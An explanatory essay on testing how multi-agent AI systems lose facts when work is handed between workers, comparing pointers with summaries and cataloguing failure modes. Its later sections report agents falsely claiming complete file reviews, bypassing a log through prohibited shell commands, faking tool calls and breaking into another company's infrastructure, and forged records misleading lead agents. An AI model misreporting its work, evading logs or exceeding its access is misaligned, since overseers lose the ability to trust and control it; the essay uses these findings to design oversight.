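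The same model should write the summaries and the descriptions before anyone chooses the questions. If the model is told about the recall, it will keep the batch numbers in its summaries, and the test will miss the kind of loss that pointers are supposed to prevent.

The copy arm also serves as a check on the planted facts. If a worker that has every report in its context misses a planted fact, the fact may be too hard for the model, and its absence from the other arms is not evidence that the handover lost it.

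The token limit should cover every call, including those of helpers. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening context, recommends measuring accuracy over a range of token limits, because researchers otherwise each choose their own. For the forty reports, two natural limits are the 42,000 tokens that copying everything would use and the 126,000 that one helper per report would use.

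*Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest published comparison of labels with no labels. Agents received novels either as plain files or as sections with a one-level index, and the study logged every file they opened. With a single book, the index made no difference to Codex running GPT-5.4-mini, which searched the text for the names in each question. With twenty books, the same agent scored 0.46 on open-ended English questions with the index and 0.26 without it. It scored 0.27 with a two-level version that kept every section's description in the context. The agents could search the plain files, so that condition was easier than a list of bare numbers would be. A four-arm test should allow searching in both pointer arms or in neither.

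### Planting facts that a model cannot guess

Some of the correct answers in that study probably came from memory. With twenty books available, the agent answered some multiple-choice questions after a handful of tool calls, far too few to have read the books. In other runs, it recognised a famous novel that the benchmark had renamed. Planted facts should therefore be invented, such as a batch number that exists nowhere else.

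In *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at the software company Workday put a random code in the body of each skill and asked small Qwen models to return the code of the right one. A model could answer only if that body had entered its context. The researchers sorted the results into successes, wrong skill names, wrong codes and crashes. With 50 skills, their largest model succeeded in 13% of runs when the system loaded every skill in full and in 72% when the model chose which to open. With 100 skills, the full text overflowed the 32,000-token window and every run that loaded it crashed, while models that opened skills on demand succeeded in 79% to 100% of runs. With 20 skills, one model did worse opening skills on demand (38%) than with every skill loaded (68%). Each percentage comes from 72 runs, but all the tasks were about the same five skills, so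 the percentages are less certain than 72 independent runs would make them.

A planted fact needs testing before the experiment starts. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, planted defects in sets of files and listed every file and line that a reader needs to find each one. They then checked that a model reading only those files reported the defect, that a model reading them with the defect removed did not, and that every listed file was necessary. In the recall example, the last check would catch a batch number that also appears in another document, such as a delivery list.

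Some test questions should be indirect, meaning that they depend on a fact without mentioning it. *Keep It InMind* (2026) tested memory systems that store facts about a user. Most of them returned a fact almost perfectly when asked for it directly. With indirect questions, the fact reached the answering model in only 0.8% to 5.6% of runs with one embedding model and 2.4% to 12.0% with another. One system could recall a user's tree-nut allergy and still recommended macarons. "Which stations fitted seals from batch 4471?" is a direct question, while "Which pumps can safely run over the weekend?" is indirect because it needs the same three reports but doesn't mention seals or a batch.

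Exact wording is easy to score because it is either present or missing. *AppSci-Bench* measured what a lead agent failed to tell its subagents by checking 292 finished programs for field names. For instructions and warnings, the score should also record whether the wording is still as strong. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) used a model to check handoffs for missing parts of a fixed restriction. It flagged 28.3% of 120 handoffs that reworded the restriction around a deadline, and none of 120 that passed it on directly. "Do not restart pump 17" can become "check pump 17 before restarting", and a scorer that looks only for the pump number would count it as intact.

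### Three chances to lose a fact

For a fact behind a pointer to reach the answer, the store has to hold it intact, a worker has to open it, and that worker has to use it. If no fact can arrive by another route,

share of facts in the answer = share stored intact × share of those opened × share of those used.

In an invented example, a test plants 1,000 facts behind pointers, and the store keeps 990 of them intact. Workers open 792 of those and use 752, so the three factors are 0.99, 0.80 and 0.95, with a product of about 0.75. In the summary arm, 600 of the 1,000 facts appear in the summaries and 582 reach the answer, which gives 0.60 × 0.97 ≈ 0.58.

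Pointers do better here, and they would improve most if workers opened more of them. Of the 248 facts lost with pointers, 198 were in reports that nobody opened. Opening every needed pointer would raise the result from 0.75 to 0.94, while perfect storage would raise it only to 0.76 and perfect use to 0.79. If workers opened fewer than 62% of the needed pointers, the summaries would do better.

A complete answer to the recall question needs three facts. If each fact is lost independently, the chance of getting all three is 0.75³, or about 0.42, with pointers and 0.58³, or about 0.20, with summaries, so most answers would be incomplete in both arms.

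Real losses can be far from independent. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) planted ten facts in a coding agent's work and let the system summarise its context repeatedly. Without a separate store for the facts, 106 of 108 summaries contained none of them. The other two contained all ten, because one of the agent's searches had happened to bring the facts back into its context. When the system added a store of the facts to the context, 53 of 138 summaries contained all ten and 85 contained none. If three facts always survive or disappear together, the chance of a complete answer with pointers stays at 0.75. If the losses fall on different facts each time, it could be as low as 0.26. It is therefore safer to count complete answers directly than to cube the average survival rate of a single fact.

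The test also has to be large enough. A standard calculation for comparing two proportions gives about 116 independent facts per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.75 and 0.58. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,100 per arm. Ten facts from one document count as fewer than ten independent facts if they tend to be lost together.

A program can check storage by computing a short fingerprint of each text when it is saved and again when a worker reads it. Folio, the outline system of Ruan and colleagues, does this for its source records. It also rebuilt the outline text from its files after each of 809 folds and found one mismatch, in a run that the researchers had already discarded. A storage rate of 0.99 or better therefore seems realistic for original documents. The rate would be lower for findings that subagents write, because a subagent can leave out the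 batch number before saving them.

The 0.95 for use may be too high. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines that revealed it had entered their context, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Noticing a defect is harder than copying out a batch number, so the rate for the recall question could well be higher than 83.2%. With 0.83 in place of 0.95, the pointer result would be 0.66.

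The survey mentioned above also includes a small version of the test with two of the arms. A model with 1.5 billion parameters read a long document in chunks, with twelve planted facts spread through it. When the model repeatedly replaced its notes with a new summary, it recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts at the end. When the chunks stayed in an archive and the system fetched the relevant one for each question, recall was about 95%. Because the system did the fetching, the experiment didn't test whether the model would fail to open a useful chunk. It shows what pointers can achieve with a tiny model when opening is nearly automatic.

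### Six failures and how to tell them apart

A log of pointer openings can help explain why a fact went missing. Each time a worker opens a pointer, the store records the worker, the time, the pointer, the version and the lines it sent. It also keeps the labels each worker saw. For each missing fact, the tester finds the report that contains it and looks up that report in the log.

| Failure | What the log contains | Check | Repair |
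|---|---|---|---|
| Never opened | No opening of the report | Rerun the task with the report pasted in | Have a program list unopened pointers and send each to a helper |
| Misled by the label | A worker saw the label and opened other reports | Rerun with a label that mentions the fact | Write labels from the full text and search the text as well |
| Opened but ignored | A worker received the line, but the answer lacks the fact | Rerun with only that line | Store smaller items and have helpers fill in fixed fields |
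| Invented or broken pointer | An error, or a different item from the one intended | Compare each request with the store's list of names | Reject unknown names and reply with the valid ones |
| Repeated opening | The same pointer many times before the budget ran out | Count the openings of each pointer | Save a finding when a worker first makes it, and limit repeats |
| Missed connection | Two different workers opened the two reports | Give both reports to one worker | Send the linking details to a single reader |

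The version number also reveals stale reads.

Agents often leave material unopened, even when told to read all of it. Smyth and colleagues asked coding agents to review sets of files in five scenarios, such as a security audit of a billing service. The files fitted in every model's context window, but in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file completely unread. The count was lenient, because a single line that appeared in no other file was enough for a file to count as opened. Claude Fable 5 opened every file in 47 of 100 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 41 and Grok 4.6 in 18. The researchers designed the scenarios to require thorough reading, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates do not apply to agent work in general. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

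Subagents reduced the problem but did not remove it. In a further 1,200 runs, subagents were either required or prohibited, and requiring them raised the share of runs that covered every file for both the Claude and the GPT models. It is more reliable to let ordinary code assign the work than to let the agents decide. A loop can give each report to a subagent, as the root model's code does in the recursive method of Zhang and colleagues, and it won't skip a report because the title looks uninteresting.

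A label can mislead without being false. *MemFail* (2026) describes a memory system that was told that Amara writes postcards to her old teacher only when she is in her hometown. The system returned a note that gave the condition as "only during certain visits to places". Asked whether she would write one from a distant resort, the model answered "Maybe", when the right answer was no. In the log, a misleading label looks much like neglect, because the worker didn't open the source in either case. Rerunning the task with a better label shows which one happened. If the worker now opens the source, the label was at fault. If the source stays unopened, the worker was not looking for sources to open.

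### Material that a worker opened without using it

Much of what agents open is of no use to them, so ignoring a report is not in itself a failure. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that agents later referred to only 27% of the tokens their tools returned, and to nothing in 36% of the outputs. With planted facts, the tester knows which lines the answer required and can tell whether ignoring a report did harm.

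Studies of memory systems disagree about whether more errors come from material the system never opened or from material it opened but didn't use. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports that in three systems, 61% to 62% of errors came after the system had retrieved the memory it needed. In *Mem2ActBench* (2026), where agents had to fill in a tool's settings from earlier conversations, missing evidence was the largest category of error even for strong systems, though unused evidence made up a growing share as systems improved. The tasks differ, and the answer probably also varies by system.

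The definition of "reached" matters at least as much. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 memory set-ups on facts about users and examined 300 questions in detail. For one set-up, 7.0% of the questions failed because the right conversation was out of reach, 73.3% failed although it was within reach, and 19.7% succeeded. *MemTrace* concludes that using evidence is the main bottleneck. But it counted a conversation as within reach if a simple search tool could find it, even if the set-up had not shown the model the relevant passage. When the evidence was supplied directly, between 80.4% and 83.9% of the failed questions were answered correctly. Many of those failures were therefore probably opening failures, and a log of what each worker received would have counted them as such.

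Supplying the evidence in stages shows where a failure lies. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) did this for 722 cases in which a memory system could state a user's preference but then gave advice that ignored it. The researchers first added the conversation passage containing the preference. If this corrected the advice, retrieval had failed. Otherwise, they added the preference as a plain sentence. If the advice was then right, the model had failed to understand the passage, and if it was still wrong, the model could not apply what it knew.

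For station 29, the tester would paste in the report and, if that didn't work, the sentence "Station 29 fitted a seal from batch 4471". If only the sentence works, the model probably did not recognise "lot 4471" as the same batch, and a helper that copies batch numbers into a fixed field would solve the problem. *MemAudit* (2026) adds a check that gives the model everything in the store. If the fact is still missing from the answer, the store may never have held it.

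### Bad names, loops and split evidence

Published counts of invented pointers are hard to find. The closest parallel comes from *ClawsBench* (2026), in which agents had to operate office software from a command line. Without a description of the available commands, they made over a thousand errors by inventing commands. An agent that has lost its list of reports may similarly ask for a "report 41" that doesn't exist. The error is harmless if the store rejects the name, but if the store returns the nearest match, the worker will read the wrong report without any sign of the error.

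Workers loop when they lose track of what they have already read. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) studied agents that answer questions about data and grouped them by behaviour. Compacting the context hardly changed how the most thorough agents worked, but among agents that tended to give up early, it raised the share of long, repetitive runs from 11% to 23%. A larger budget only lengthens such a loop. Saving the finding, as Folio's dossier does, is better, as is having the store return a note that the worker opened this report four steps ago and recorded no batch number.

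Missed connections are the hardest errors to catch because each step looks correct on its own. A tester can plant one by adding the line "same seals as station 17" to report 22, so that the correct answer now has four stations. The helper with report 22 finds no batch number and replies "No", the helper with report 17 replies "Yes", and the lead lists three stations. Giving both reports to one worker checks whether splitting them caused the error. To fix it, each helper can return the batch number and any reference to another station, and a single reader can compare those fields. OOLONG-Pairs, the task in which models had to find matching pairs of users, is a useful template for such questions.

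None of the studies here gives a rate for this failure, and a common way of counting would hide it. Smyth and colleagues added the subagents' reading to the main agent's, so a defect counted as read even if two subagents had each seen half of the evidence. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) has a category for it, fragmented relations, which covers cases where a memory system keeps two related items but loses the link between them. Two annotators classified every failure independently and then settled their disagreements. A team that runs the four-arm test could classify its failures the same way if its log records which worker opened each report.

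### What the log gives a supervisor

Outside a test, nobody knows in advance which facts the answer should contain, but the log is still useful for finding conclusions that rest on incomplete reading. Suppose an answer ends with "No other station fitted seals from this batch". That claim depends on all forty reports. If the log shows that only 31 were opened, a program can identify the nine unread reports without judging the answer, and send them to helpers before anyone acts on the list.

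An agent's own report is unreliable evidence of what it read. Among the runs in which Smyth and colleagues found unread files, 52.8% of the final reports claimed a complete review, and another 27.5% did not mention the gap. Rates varied by model, but every model gave misleading reports for more than half of its incomplete reviews. Subagents did not make the reports more honest. When the instructions required subagents and coverage was still incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports, depending on the model, failed to disclose it. A model judged the reports from their final text, but the researchers used the record of each agent's actions to determine which files it had opened.

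Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

A log of this kind should record the lines that a worker received, not just its requests, because an agent can open a file and see only its first page. Among the runs that opened every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

You can't tell from the log whether a worker understood what it read. If a worker opens report 29, sees "lot 4471" and replies "No", the log looks the same as if the report had been irrelevant. The defects that agents failed to report after reading all the evidence, about one in six, are failures of this kind. A reasonable check is to have a second worker answer the same question about a sample of the opened reports, although both workers may make the same mistake.

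A worker that never opened a pointer may still have reached the right conclusion. The agents that answered questions about famous novels without reading them often did. The log shows only that their answers were not based on the files, and a supervisor of the recall would want an answer that was.

Agents may also bypass the log. In the experiment with ten planted facts, the agent without a store recovered the missing facts by searching the system's own saved records with shell commands, which its instructions had prohibited in every phase. A log that covered only the official store would not have recorded this. More seriously, an agent may falsify the record. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts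 contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The program that runs the store should therefore write the log in a place where no worker can edit it.

### False text in a shared store

A shared store passes on false statements unchanged, just as it does true ones, whether they are mistakes or attempts to mislead the workers. Keeping the originals helps a reader who checks them, but it also keeps the false text available. Summaries can drop signs that a record is suspect. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), a lead agent relied on a weaker subagent's summary of stored records, some of them forged. The summary kept the warning signs in only 96 of 180 cases, while lead agents that compared the original records detected the forgeries.

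The usual safeguard is to record who wrote each item, when, and from which source, and to show this to whoever opens it. A worker can then give an engineer's signed report more weight than an unsigned correction that arrived an hour ago. The store has to attach the author's name itself, because a name written in the text could be false. If station 17's correction turns out to be false, the supervisor can use these records and the opening log to find every worker that opened it and rerun their work from the original report.
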